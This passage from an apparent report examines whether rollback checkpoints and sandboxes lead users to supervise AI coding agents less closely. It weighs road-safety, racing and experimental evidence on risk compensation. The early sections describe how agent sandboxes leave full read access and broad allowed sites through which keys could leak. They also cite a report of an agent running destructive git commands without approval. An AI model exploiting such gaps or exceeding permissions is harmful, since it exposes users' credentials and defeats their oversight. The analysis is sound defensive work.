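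Restoring an agent can also bring back used approvals. If a manager approves a deletion and the user later restores the agent to a point before it carried out the deletion, the agent may still hold the approval. In the tests, a service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected the reused approval, while one that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it.

A retry is safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt never happened, repeating the action has no further effect, or the receiver discards duplicates (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). After a restore, Gemini CLI offers the user the original tool call again. This is harmless for a file edit, since the restore has also removed the first edit. But if the programmer's agent has already emailed the warehouse, repeating the call sends a second email.

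So using rollback can increase out-of-scope harm even if users grant the same autonomy and take the same care as before. In the elasticity model, this harm rose only because users granted more autonomy or took less care.

For payments, the usual remedy is a compensating action such as a refund. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) stresses that this is a separate operation, which needs its own permissions and can itself fail. Even when it succeeds, it may not reverse everything that followed from the original action. If a customer missed her rent because the money was gone for a week, a refund doesn't undo that. Some actions have no adequate compensation, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a sent email.

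### What a sandbox leaves exposed

Some agents run without a sandbox unless the user turns one on. Zhong and colleagues found that Codex and Cursor had their sandboxes on by default, that Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot in VS Code left the choice to the user, and that OpenCode had no sandbox. According to documentation from mid-2026, the sandbox is still on by default in Codex and Cursor. OpenAI now describes a different Linux mechanism from the one Zhong and colleagues compared, but by default Codex's commands can still write only to the project's workspace and can't use the network.

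A sandbox can put the project inside it at greater risk if it replaces approval prompts. In February 2026, a Cursor user reported in the thread *Agent executes destructive git commands without confirmation* that the agent didn't ask before running Git commands that discard work. A reply confirmed that in sandbox mode Cursor ignored the user's list of commands allowed to run without approval, and conceded that the interface didn't explain this well. Codex reduces part of this risk by making Git's history folder read-only, so the agent can still damage current files but is less likely to destroy the saved versions.

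Sandboxes usually restrict writing much more than reading. According to Cursor's *Terminal*, sandboxed commands can write to the workspace but read the whole filesystem. Anthropic described a similar default for Claude Code's sandbox in May 2026, where commands could read the entire computer except for certain folders. A sandboxed command may therefore be able to copy the programmer's login key even if it can't change it.

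The network rules determine whether a stolen key can leave the machine. Claude Code's sandbox checks the name of the site that a command connects to but not what the command sends there. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad site such as github.com can let data leak, since anyone can have an account there. Cursor's default list of allowed sites, which applies when the user turns on network access, includes github.com. Leaving it out would be safer, but many programmers need it to download code.

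Credentials that users put inside the sandbox are also exposed. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access inside a container, a sealed-off environment for running software, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including the Codex login details. The cloud version of Codex removes user-configured secrets before the agent starts work. This is a stronger protection than a network rule, because the agent can't leak secrets it doesn't have.

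Some of an agent's tools don't run in the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox confines shell commands, while the file-editing tools follow separate permission rules. When Claude controls the screen, it uses the user's real desktop. As of May 2026, if the sandbox couldn't start on the user's computer, Claude Code by default showed a warning and ran the commands unsandboxed. A user who missed the warning could have kept supervising the agent as though the sandbox were running. Cursor's fallback on Linux is safer, since it asks for approval when the computer can't support the sandbox.

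### How visible these limits are

Users who read Anthropic's and Microsoft's documentation will find the main gaps in their checkpoints stated plainly. The wider literature on agents is less informative. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined which parts of each system a reader could reconstruct from public sources. They reviewed 63 sources on agents, including 46 research papers and 17 other documents, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks.

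Of the 63 sources, 40 clearly described the tools an agent could use, and 37 clearly described the records of what it did. Only 2, both research papers, clearly described recovery, which we defined as a way to undo, compensate for, pause or otherwise repair an effect on the outside world. Retrying the task did not count. Another 38 described recovery in part, often explaining how to restore files but not what happens to messages already sent.

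Checkpoint placement was clear in 6 of the 63 sources. Shi and DiFranzo use "checkpoint" to mean a pause or review before a consequential action, which is closer to an approval prompt than to a saved state. Many more sources mentioned human review without specifying when it happened or which actions it covered.

One person did the main coding, and the sample favoured sources with a lot of technical detail. The audit also measured only what the public can see, so a system with excellent recovery could score badly if its developers never described that recovery. The audit's low numbers therefore aren't evidence that agents lack recovery, but they do suggest that users will often have trouble finding out what they can undo. This makes it easier to overrate the coverage, as the mistaken user in the elasticity model did. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember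 past work, used a different method and found a similar shortage. Only 27 of the 435 works it coded had any rollback mechanism.

### Coverage by action

The table below applies these limits to actions the programmer's agent might take. "Prevented" means the safeguard can stop the effect from reaching the real system. For approval prompts, this assumes she reads the prompt, understands it and refuses when she should. For staging, it assumes she has a staging environment for that kind of action and checks the result before releasing it. The last column gives the best remedy available without any of the four safeguards.

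| Agent's action | Approval prompt | Sandbox | Checkpoint | Staging | Other remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a project file with an editing tool | Prevented | Uncovered | Reversible | Prevented | Reversible from Git, if she had committed the file |
| Deletes a project file with a shell command | Prevented | Uncovered | Uncovered in most products | Prevented | Reversible from Git, if she had committed the file |
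| Changes a file outside the project with a shell command | Prevented | Prevented | Uncovered | Prevented, if staging extends beyond the project | Reversible from a backup |
| Leaks a password through a shell command | Prevented, if the prompt reveals it | Prevented, unless the site is on the allowed list | Uncovered | Uncovered | Partly compensable, by changing the password |
| Changes the development database | Prevented | Uncovered, if commands can reach the database | Uncovered in most products; reversible in Replit if she selects it | Prevented | Reversible from a backup |
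| Deletes the production database | Prevented | Prevented, if it blocks the connection | Uncovered | Prevented | Reversible from a backup, without the latest orders |
| Sends an email through a connector | Prevented | Uncovered | Uncovered; a restore may lead to a second email | Prevented, with an outbox | Partly compensable, by sending a correction |
| Makes a payment through a connector | Prevented | Uncovered | Uncovered; a restore may lead to a second payment | Prevented, if payments wait for release | Compensable, by a refund |
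| Closes a browser tab with an unsaved draft | Prevented | Uncovered | Uncovered | Uncovered | Reversible in some browsers and editors |

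## Field evidence from cars, motor racing and medicine

Finding out how much people loosen their supervision once they have checkpoints and sandboxes means studying their behaviour, not just listing what those tools cover. Researchers have studied this kind of behaviour longest on the roads.

### Peltzman's study and its critics

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required cars to have seat belts for every occupant, steering columns that absorb the energy of a crash, tougher windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without these devices, so the devices should have been preventing about one death in six.

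Peltzman tested this by estimating from earlier data how the death rate varied with economic and other conditions, then using the result to predict the rate without the new rules. The actual rate was no lower than he predicted. Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the conclusion he held most confidently, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

His explanation was that drivers trade safety against "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and the like, and a safer car lets them have more of it for the same risk. National data over time showed deaths shifting from occupants to pedestrians, along with more nonfatal accidents. But his abstract, which LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation* reproduces, adds that cross-section data, which compare different places in the same period, did not show this pattern. Popular accounts usually leave that out.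 The discrepancy matters here because the pedestrian deaths are the part of the study that most resembles out-of-scope harm.

Peltzman was also less definite about behaviour than about deaths. In his monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, from the end of 1975, he called the evidence only "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

The method depends on the predicted death rate. If that prediction is too low, rules that saved thousands of lives will seem to have saved none. Joksch's *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976) reconstructed the equations and found them too unstable to use for prediction. It also argued that Peltzman had picked some variables arbitrarily and left out important factors, and that his conclusions about young drivers didn't match their accident record.

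Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had grouped motorcyclists with other people outside cars, whose deaths had risen in his data. If more people take up motorcycling, more of them will die however carefully car drivers behave. When Robertson allowed for the involvement of cars and motorcycles and removed variables he thought were distorting the results, the same model implied that regulation had reduced deaths, and he found no effect on pedestrians.

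Garbacz (1985) re-estimated the model with richer data in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* and found little or no offset. Crandall and Graham had found some, but much less than the engineering gain. The critics agree that the rules saved lives but disagree on whether drivers compensated a little or not at all. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they all re-examined one country's experience with one set of rules.

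### Seat-belt laws

Seat-belt laws allowed a better test because American states passed them at different times. New York was the first, in December 1984, and by 1997 every state but New Hampshire had followed. Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) combined data on traffic deaths in all the states from 1983 to 1997 with roadside counts of how many people wore belts.

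Cohen and Einav looked separately at deaths among people inside cars and deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Seat belts don't protect the second group, so if belted drivers become more careless, deaths in that group should rise. The table shows how deaths per mile driven changed for each 1% rise in belt use, for each method of comparison.

| Comparison | Occupants | Non-occupants |
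|---|---|---|
| All states and years together | +0.11% | +0.16% |
| Each state with itself over time | −0.05% | −0.12% |
| Only changes in belt use that the laws caused | −0.13% | −0.04%, indistinguishable from zero |

The first row is not the strong support for Peltzman that it appears to be, because it also implies that belts kill the people who wear them. That result probably arises because people buckle up more where driving is dangerous. Comparing each state with itself over time removes the lasting differences between states, but a state may respond to a year with many deaths by campaigning for belt use. The third row addresses this by using only the changes in belt use that new laws produced. Cohen and Einav argue that politics and the legislative calendar set the timing of those laws, and they found no sign that a trend in deaths had prompted the laws.

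The estimate for non-occupants is imprecise. A 95% confidence interval calculated from its standard error runs from a 0.28% fall in deaths to a 0.20% rise, so non-occupant deaths could rise by a larger percentage than occupant deaths fall. But about 35,000 occupants died each year, compared with about 5,000 non-occupants. If belt use rose by a tenth, the central estimate for occupants implies about 465 fewer deaths, while the top of the interval for non-occupants implies about 98 more, which would cancel about a fifth of the gain.

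The result is reassuring largely because most of the people who died on American roads were inside cars, where seat belts could help them. For an agent that mainly handles payments and customer email, most of the harm could come from actions that checkpoints and undo can't reverse.

Counting bystander deaths also can't capture all the compensation. A belted driver who crashes more often endangers herself too, which would show up as a smaller benefit to occupants. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the government's figure of 5,536. But they attributed the gap to the official method, which measured belt use among drivers in fatal crashes. They also checked accident counts in 17 states over six years and found no significant effect of belt use, though police forces record minor accidents inconsistently.

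In one version of the analysis, seat belt laws with primary enforcement were associated with about 9% more deaths among non-occupants, a result that stayed unexplained. Primary enforcement lets the police stop a driver merely for not wearing a belt, while secondary enforcement lets them fine her for it only after stopping her for something else. Cohen and Einav doubted that careless driving was the cause, since the result disappeared in another version of the analysis and didn't fit their findings on belt use.

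Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the study and extended it to 2019, by which time another 21 states had moved from secondary to primary enforcement. Primary enforcement was associated with 5 to 9% fewer deaths among occupants. The earlier rise in non-occupant deaths was no longer statistically significant, and most of their other estimates for this group were close to zero. But when they gave populous states more weight, the move to primary enforcement was associated with more non-occupant deaths in three of four versions of the analysis. A small effect on non-occupants therefore remains possible, but it will be hard to confirm or rule out because states don't record how much people walk or cycle.

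Other evidence on belts supports the same conclusion. Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a book chapter by the traffic researcher Leonard Evans, compares the effects engineers would expect from changes with the actual effects. For compulsory belts, Evans estimates that drivers' responses did something between offsetting 10% of the expected benefit and adding 20% to it. They could add to it because fastening a belt may remind a driver that she could crash. Field studies found that drivers forced by law to wear belts drove much as unbelted drivers would have. Evans also reports that when American states repealed their motorcycle helmet laws, deaths rose about as much as one would expect if riders without helmets had taken no extra care.

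### Brakes, airbags and painted crosswalks

Drivers seem to respond more to equipment that changes how a car handles. Rumar and colleagues, whose work Evans describes, secretly measured the speed of Swedish cars on a bend. Cars with studded tyres went faster but still had a larger margin before they would skid, so their drivers had used only part of the extra grip for speed. Drivers who fit studded tyres may differ from those who don't.

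The same difficulty affects studies of antilock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard. The Fraser Institute reports that drivers who had them tended to follow the car in front more closely. German insurers found that cars with antilock brakes crashed more often than similar cars without them, but riskier drivers may have been more likely to buy them. A trial in Munich avoided this problem by assigning taxi drivers to cars at random.

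Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, recall their 2006 study with Fred Mannering, in which riskier driving appeared to offset the effectiveness of early airbags and antilock brakes. This is a far larger response than Cohen and Einav found for belts, even though an airbag, like a belt, protects people only in a crash. One possible reason is that the two studies concern different people. Laws pushed reluctant drivers into wearing belts, while many early owners of airbags may have sought a safer car.

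Evans saw a general pattern in cases like these. He knew of no case where road users had responded measurably to a safety improvement they couldn't notice, such as a steel beam inside a car door. Drivers respond readily to better brakes, headlights and grip, which they feel all the time. They respond little to devices that only make a crash less deadly, because death on any one trip is too unlikely to influence how they drive. He compared this with criminologists' view that the chance of being caught deters people more than the size of the penalty. The finding on early airbags doesn't fit his pattern.

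Some protections make people less safe because people overestimate them. In a study that Evans describes, Herms counted collisions over five years at 400 painted crosswalks and 400 unpainted ones. Cars hit 177 pedestrians on the painted crosswalks and 31 on the others. More people used the painted ones, but the rate per pedestrian was still about twice as high. Evans suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel secure when drivers were taking no more care than before. This explanation is sensible, but it is a guess, because Herms did not measure how often pedestrians looked before stepping out. If it is right, the pedestrians made a similar mistake to a user who believes that her checkpoints cover everything.

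### Motor racing

Data from NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, avoids many of the problems of road data. Officials record every race, the rules specify the safety equipment, and a researcher can follow the same drivers on the same tracks as their cars become safer. Russell Sobel gave these reasons for studying NASCAR in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007).

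Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found that NASCAR drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. The study used races from 1972 to 1993, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). Accidents increased but total injuries fell, as the racing news site Jayski (2007) reported, so the recklessness offset only part of the safety gain.

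Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a later rule that made drivers wear a head-and-neck restraint. The restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but accidents per race went up. So did the risk to spectators and pit crews, whom the restraint does not protect. This is Peltzman's pattern in a much cleaner setting, with a very large safety gain for the people protected and some added harm to others.

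Andrew Maness later analysed 662 NASCAR races from 1994 to 2013. The blog Sex, Drugs, Economics (2014) reports that he found up to 3.8% more recklessness for each 10% improvement in driver safety. He also estimated that the restraint, softer track barriers and a redesigned car together produced 3.6% more wrecked vehicles. By both estimates, drivers seem to have offset well under half of the safety improvement.

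The estimated offset is larger in Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, which is a full offset. Drivers also responded more strongly when the analysis covered only changes that made a given accident less likely to kill them. Evans's pattern would suggest the opposite, but racing drivers in that period had good reason to think about the risk of being killed.

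Risk compensation in racing is probably an upper limit for most other activities, because racers gain so much from a little extra speed. Evans notes that Indianapolis 500 drivers historically had 1,400 times as many deaths per mile as ordinary drivers, and doubts that the same process governs racing and ordinary driving. A programmer who hands work to an agent falls somewhere between racers and commuters, because she gains much more from giving the agent extra autonomy than a commuter does from speed, but she rarely competes directly with anyone.

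### HIV prevention

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is a medical example of how behaviour and outcome can move in opposite directions. People without HIV take this medicine to avoid catching the virus, but it does not protect against gonorrhoea, chlamydia or syphilis.

Studies that follow people after they start PrEP have often recorded less condom use and more diagnoses of other sexually transmitted infections, while HIV remains rare among those who take the medicine consistently. The rise in diagnoses overstates the change in behaviour, because people on PrEP usually have a check-up every three months and doctors find infections they would otherwise have missed. Some people also start PrEP because they already expect to take more risks.

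Even if all of the rise were real, preventing HIV would usually be worth it, because antibiotics cure most cases of the other infections and nothing routinely cures HIV. Checkpoints, by contrast, often protect against mild harms, such as a broken order form, but not against permanent ones, such as a leaked customer list.

### Why the record is contested

Much road-safety research uses police reports, which exist only when there has been a crash. Suppose a belt cuts the chance of dying in a crash from 2% to 1%, but belted drivers crash 50% more often. Deaths per driver will fall by only a quarter, but a researcher using the reports will find that belts halve the risk of dying in a crash. She can't detect the increase in crashes because her data leave out the trips that ended safely.

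Maheshri and Winston think this flaw is fatal. They make a similar complaint about the crash-test estimate that seat belts cut deaths by 45%, because the tests hold behaviour fixed. In their view, state-level data can support sound conclusions only on the few questions for which a change in the law happens to create a fair comparison.

The criticism of crash tests is too harsh. The tests estimate a safety feature's benefit with driver behaviour held fixed, and without that estimate nobody can say how much of the benefit drivers offset by taking more risks. The tests are misleading only when people read them as forecasts of what will happen on the road.

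Totals for whole states or countries are also hard to interpret, because many things change at once. The US road death rate fell by about 3% a year on average from 1920 to 2010, so a simple before-and-after comparison will make almost any safety rule seem to have worked. Peltzman tried to remove the trend, and he and his critics argued mostly about whether he had done it properly.

Selection can bias these comparisons in either direction. Drivers who wear belts are less likely to speed or drive drunk, so comparing them with unbelted drivers makes belts look better than they are. Buyers of antilock brakes may be riskier drivers than average, which would make the brakes look worse than they are. People who switch on checkpoints or a sandbox also choose to do so, and they may be unusually careful or about to give the agent something dangerous.

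Some of the disagreement comes from using different measures. In the NASCAR results, the safety equipment led to more accidents but fewer injuries. Researchers who each report only one of these findings can seem to contradict each other, even though both findings are correct.

### The dispute over risk homeostasis

Some striking cases support Wilde's theory that people return to a target level of risk. Sweden and Iceland each switched from driving on the left to the right. People in both countries expected more accidents at first, but deaths fell substantially. The theory easily explains this, since drivers who suddenly felt in more danger than they would accept took more care. Serious injuries and deaths also decline when roads become slippery, even though crashes may rise.

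Evans replied that if drivers held their risk constant, that risk should be roughly equal across roads and decades. Deaths per mile were more than nine times as high on one class of American rural road as on urban interstates, and more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. Wilde's theory has drivers target risk per hour rather than per mile, but Evans argued that no reasonable conversion could remove differences that large.

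Defenders of homeostasis can reply that drivers may misjudge how dangerous each kind of road is, or that the target level of risk may have fallen since 1921. Both could be true, but unless someone measures the target separately, the theory can explain any accident rate. Evans complained that its supporters reinterpreted it after each refutation until no one could test it, and he compared debating it to debating whether the earth is flat. His tone is unfair to an idea that, as he admits, made researchers think about drivers' motives. But he was right on the evidence. Belt laws cut occupants' deaths by 5 to 9% and still do so years later, which contradicts a theory of full offset.

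Refuting risk homeostasis does not refute risk compensation in general, although people treat it as if it did. Evans thought it almost impossible that something as visible as a belt or a helmet would have no effect on behaviour, and his own survey includes many partial offsets. A company would make the same mistake with AI agents if it took a fall in its total losses as proof that its staff were supervising the agents as closely as before.

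### Hedlund's conditions, applied to agents

Hedlund gave four conditions that make risk compensation likely: people can see the safety measure, feel its effect, have a motive to change their behaviour, and have enough control to change it. He was writing about injuries, so applying these conditions to AI agents is an inference.

Checkpoints meet the first condition for anyone who has used the rewind menu. They meet the second unusually well because a programmer may roll back a bad edit several times a week, whereas a driver may never learn what her seat belt does in a crash. Evans thought drivers ignored belts because crashes are so rare, a reason that doesn't apply to file damage. Like a belt, a checkpoint reduces only the severity of a mistake, but using one is closer to a driver's daily experience of good brakes.

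A sandbox is harder to notice than a checkpoint. When it blocks a program from sending a password to a stranger, the user may see only a failed command and be annoyed. Where the sandbox is on by default, some users may not know they have one. By this reasoning, people should compensate less for a sandbox than for checkpoints. But they do notice when having a sandbox means that approval prompts disappear, and Hedlund's conditions don't cover cases where the developer's defaults reduce supervision.

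With both safeguards, users have a strong motive to take more risk, because reading an agent's changes is slow and often dull, and a longer unsupervised run frees time for other work. Their control over how much risk they take varies more. A programmer working alone can turn on auto-approve or hand over a bigger task whenever she likes. An employee whose company fixes the permissions can't do either, but she can still approve changes without reading them, which administrators can't easily prevent.

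All four conditions therefore hold for a lone programmer with checkpoints, so she will probably compensate to some degree. The conditions don't determine how much. Seat belts are highly visible and drivers control their own speed, yet drivers' response to them was close to zero.

### Pedestrians and people outside the protected scope

If an agent emails a customer's address to the wrong person, the customer is in a similar position to Peltzman's pedestrian and to the spectators and pit crews at NASCAR races. Someone else is protected and benefits from taking more risk, while the customer suffers part of the harm without having agreed to the risk.

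The comparison with driving fails in several ways, one of which favours agents. A driver's speed affects both her own risk and the pedestrian's, whereas a programmer can let her agent edit files freely and still insist on approving every email. If she takes more risk only where the checkpoint protects her, people it doesn't protect face no extra risk. Road studies can't show whether users are this selective.

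The victim is also often the programmer herself. Her password may leak or her production database may disappear, so she has a reason to be careful that a driver doesn't have with a pedestrian. But this makes her more careful only if she knows that restoring a checkpoint won't undo the harm. Drivers know that their seat belts don't protect pedestrians, but a user can easily assume that "restore" brings back a database.

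Pedestrians can reduce their own danger, for example by looking before they cross, but the customer can't see the agent and may not know that the shop uses one. A seat belt also never injures a pedestrian directly, whereas a rollback can itself cause a second payment.

The US government records every fatal crash in detail, including those in which a pedestrian dies. Cohen and Einav needed that record to look for added harm to bystanders, which they largely did not find. No one keeps a comparable count of the passwords that agents leak or the messages they send to the wrong people, so harm could shift onto outsiders for years before anyone measured it.

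## Controlled experiments on protection and risk-taking

Most drivers in the field data chose their own safety equipment or got it because of a law that covered everyone in their state. In an experiment, the researcher decides who gets the protection and when, so it is much easier to tell whether the protection changed their behaviour. But experiments tend to be short and, for ethical reasons, not very dangerous.

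### Seat belts in a go-kart

Streff (1986), in *Driving Safety and Safety Engineering*, had 56 students drive a go-kart around an oval clay track about 100 metres long. Each student drove 15 laps, took a break and drove 15 more. Streff randomly assigned them to wear a seat belt throughout, not at all, only in the first half or only in the second, and told them to drive quickly but at a comfortable speed.

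In the first half, students with belts drove no faster than students without them. All four groups sped up in the second half, but students who had just put on a belt sped up significantly more than those who had worn one all along. No other pair of groups differed significantly, although the dissertation's abstract implies otherwise. Students who took their belts off felt less safe but didn't slow down.

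Streff explained the result as a contrast effect, in which a belt makes people feel safer mainly when they remember driving without one. On a seven-point scale, belted students rated their safety at 5.7 in the first half and unbelted students at 5.2, a gap that could easily be chance. In the second half, when many of them had just switched, the ratings were 6.0 and 5.0. A programmer whose agent once deleted her work may therefore respond strongly to a new checkpoint feature, while someone who has had checkpoints since her first session may hardly think about them.

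Streff suggested that the students who unbuckled saw no need to slow down because they had finished 15 laps without trouble. Similarly, a user who knows that Tabnine's agent stops making checkpoints in YOLO mode may keep supervising it as loosely as before because nothing has gone wrong yet.

The evidence for compensation here is fragile. Each group had only about 14 students, and those who put on a belt halfway through had been the slowest in the first half, so part of their extra gain may have been catching up. Two thirds of all the students said they drove fast for fun. The bumpy track kept the belt locked, so belted students constantly felt it holding them, which drivers on a paved road rarely do. Streff doubted that the effect was strong enough to show up in ordinary traffic. *An Experimental Test of Risk Compensation*, which he later published with his supervisor Scott Geller, claims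 only that "some" comparisons within the same person showed compensation.

### Why comparing groups can miss a change

Geller argues in ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless* that researchers can test risk compensation only by observing the same people under different conditions, since the theory is about what happens when someone starts to feel safer. He is right that comparisons between groups can easily miss the effect, but a large enough randomised trial can also show whether protection changes behaviour.

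One reason is statistical. Suppose n people drive with a belt and n others drive without one. If the standard deviation of individual speeds is σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

σ√(2/n)

If the same n people drive both ways, and their two speeds have a correlation of ρ, the standard error is

σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ = 0.9, the second figure is about a third of the first, so a researcher could detect the same effect with a tenth as many people in each condition. Programmers probably differ even more in how closely they supervise an agent than drivers do in their speed, so these differences are a serious problem for any study that compares users who have checkpoints with users who don't.

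People who are observed twice improve with practice and may guess what the researcher is looking for. Streff needed the groups that didn't switch in order to separate the effect of the belt from the effect of knowing the track.

### A Dutch test on real roads

Comparisons between groups are even more misleading when people choose their own protection. *Seat Belt Wearing and Driving Behaviour* (Janssen, 1994) investigated why deaths fell by less than expected after the Netherlands made seat belts compulsory. The riskiest drivers might have been the last to start wearing belts, or people might have driven less carefully once they wore them.

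Levelt (1992), in *Beslissingsprocessen van verkeersdeelnemers*, a review of Janssen's experiments for the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, reports that people who didn't normally wear a seat belt drove more than 100 kilometres of motorway twice, once with a belt and once without. Janssen had planned the same for people who always wore one, but most of them refused to drive unbelted.

The habitual wearers drove at an average of 109.4 km/h. The non-wearers averaged 111.1 km/h without a belt and 112.3 km/h with one, so putting on a belt made them drive 1.2 km/h faster. If Janssen had only compared the two groups as each normally drove, wearing a belt would have been associated with driving 1.7 km/h slower.

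Some of the non-wearers then promised to wear belts and came back for three more tests over the following year. They followed other cars more closely, changed lanes faster and stopped nearer to an obstacle than a control group of non-wearers who had made no promise. The share of gaps to the car in front that were under half a second rose from 5.5% to 13.4%, compared with a rise to 6.7% in the control group. The new belt wearers also drove faster at first, but that difference had disappeared by the last test. Measuring only speed would therefore have suggested that the compensation wore off.

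The groups were small, and Levelt accepts that nobody could convert these changes into a number of accidents. The experiment is still better evidence than the go-kart study, because it was done on ordinary roads and lasted long enough for habits to form. It also counts against Streff's explanation, since the new wearers reported feeling no safer than the control group. If people can take more risks without noticing that they feel safer, asking agent users whether checkpoints have made them careless isn't enough to establish whether they have.

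### A driving game with money at stake

Janssen also ran two laboratory experiments in which people chose a driving speed on a computer, and each round represented a month of driving. They lost money for every hour of driving and for every accident, and accidents became more likely and more expensive as speed rose. At the end they received 1% of what they had earned.

After 100 rounds, Janssen halved the chance of an accident at any given speed. Participants who knew about the change sped up almost immediately, until their expected accident loss per hour was back at its old level. Participants who didn't know had a 40% lower loss per hour at first, but the reduction shrank to 20% over the next 100 rounds. In the second experiment, which gave uninformed participants 200 rounds after the change, the reduction disappeared.

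This looks like strong support for Wilde's theory that people maintain a target level of risk. But Levelt pointed out that someone who only wanted to earn as much as possible would have chosen almost the same speeds. A simplified version of the game shows why. If an hour of driving costs w, and each kilometre at speed v brings an expected accident loss of kvⁿ, the total cost per kilometre is

w/v + kvⁿ

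This is lowest when

kvⁿ⁺¹ = w/n

The left side is the accident loss per hour, and the right side doesn't depend on k. If a safety measure halves k, the driver therefore does best to speed up until her loss per hour is the same as before. She has no target level of risk and is just making money. Her accident losses over the same distance fall, because she spends less time on the road.

The participants who weren't told are more relevant to AI agents, because they learned from experience alone. Levelt notes that accidents were fairly common in the game, since each decision stood for a month of driving. Agents' bad edits are common too, so a user could learn from experience to rely on rollback without reading what it covers.

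Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, report even stronger compensation in a driving simulation, where people more than made up for a change in risk on some specific behaviours. They may not have been in more danger overall, because a driver can overcompensate with her speed and still gain from the protection in other ways.

### Antilock brakes in Munich taxis

*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a Munich trial in which researchers randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without antilock brakes. To test the prediction from risk homeostasis that the brakes would not reduce accidents in the long run, they collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

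Evans reports in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that the two groups of taxis crashed equally often but had different kinds of crashes. The crashes that the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than the ones they prevented, so the total harm probably fell. Counting only crashes would have suggested that the brakes' safety benefit was fully offset, when adding up the damage would have shown a partial offset. For agents, counting failed tasks or rollbacks could mislead in the same way.

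An equal number of crashes doesn't by itself prove that drivers became less careful. Evans found in American crash data that cars with antilock brakes were 32% less likely to hit the car in front on wet roads but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops sooner is harder for the next driver to avoid, even if its own driver behaves as before. The Munich researchers had stronger grounds for blaming behaviour because they also studied how the taxi drivers drove. They identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating what the brakes could do in some conditions.

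American tests suggest that drivers respond to antilock brakes only if they know about them. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001) describes a closed-course experiment in which one group of drivers had antilock brakes, heard about their benefits and practised with them. These drivers drove faster and waited longer before braking than a control group that had ordinary brakes and no explanation. The explanation may have mattered as much as the brakes, since the same drivers received both.

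On public roads in Ohio, Mazzae and colleagues secretly measured the speeds of passing cars and used their number plates to find out which had antilock brakes. Cars with the brakes were slightly faster at each site, but the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. The researchers concluded that drivers don't compensate for antilock brakes in real driving. Their evidence is too weak to support that conclusion because they compared different drivers, and the Dutch seat-belt results show how easily such a comparison can miss a change in behaviour.

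Another, simpler explanation for the weak result is that many drivers had little reason to drive differently. In a national telephone survey from the same research programme, many didn't know what antilock brakes did or whether their own car had them.

### Bicycle helmets and protective gear

If protection made people take more risks of every kind, checkpoints that restore files could also make a user careless about emails, which they can't undo. *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) suggests that this is possible. Gamble and Walker told participants that they were wearing an eye tracker, and mounted it on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Participants with helmets scored higher on risk-taking and sensation-seeking, even though a helmet couldn't protect them from the risks in the laboratory tasks.

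Gamble and Walker think that the helmet unconsciously brought safety to mind and made people bolder in general. This doesn't fit well with Streff's contrast effect, because the participants weren't comparing the helmet with anything or thinking of it as protection. A helmet also differs from a cap in weight and fit, and wearing one indoors is odd, so something other than safety may have affected the scores. One laboratory experiment is weak support for the idea that undo for files makes people careless about everything else, especially since a helmet sits on the person's head while a checkpoint is just a menu item for most of the working day.

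Evidence from actual cycling is mixed. *Risk Compensation* reports on 587 cyclists in a controlled trial of helmet promotion, with speeds measured from 2,621 video recordings. Men rode at 19.2 km/h with helmets and 16.8 km/h without them, while women rode at 16.5 and 16.1 km/h. The researchers judged the extra speed too small to cancel the helmet's protection. However, the cyclists chose whether to wear a helmet, so men who planned to ride fast may have been more likely to wear one.

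*Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a systematic review of meta-analyses, finds it unclear whether changes in cyclists' behaviour raise or lower injuries, but argues that the protection probably outweighs any such effect. In *Understanding children's injury-risk behavior*, Morrongiello, Walpole and Lasenby (2006) compared how children ran an obstacle course with and without safety gear, and found that wearing the gear can lead children to take more risks.

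### Paying people to run an unknown program

In the experiment closest to an agent user's situation, people decided whether to run unfamiliar software on their own computers. For *It's All About The Benjamins* (2011), Christin, Egelman and colleagues posted a task on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, that paid people to download a program and run it for an hour without being told what it did. The program was harmless, but participants had no way to check that. The researchers posted the task weekly for five weeks and raised the payment each time, from one cent to one dollar.

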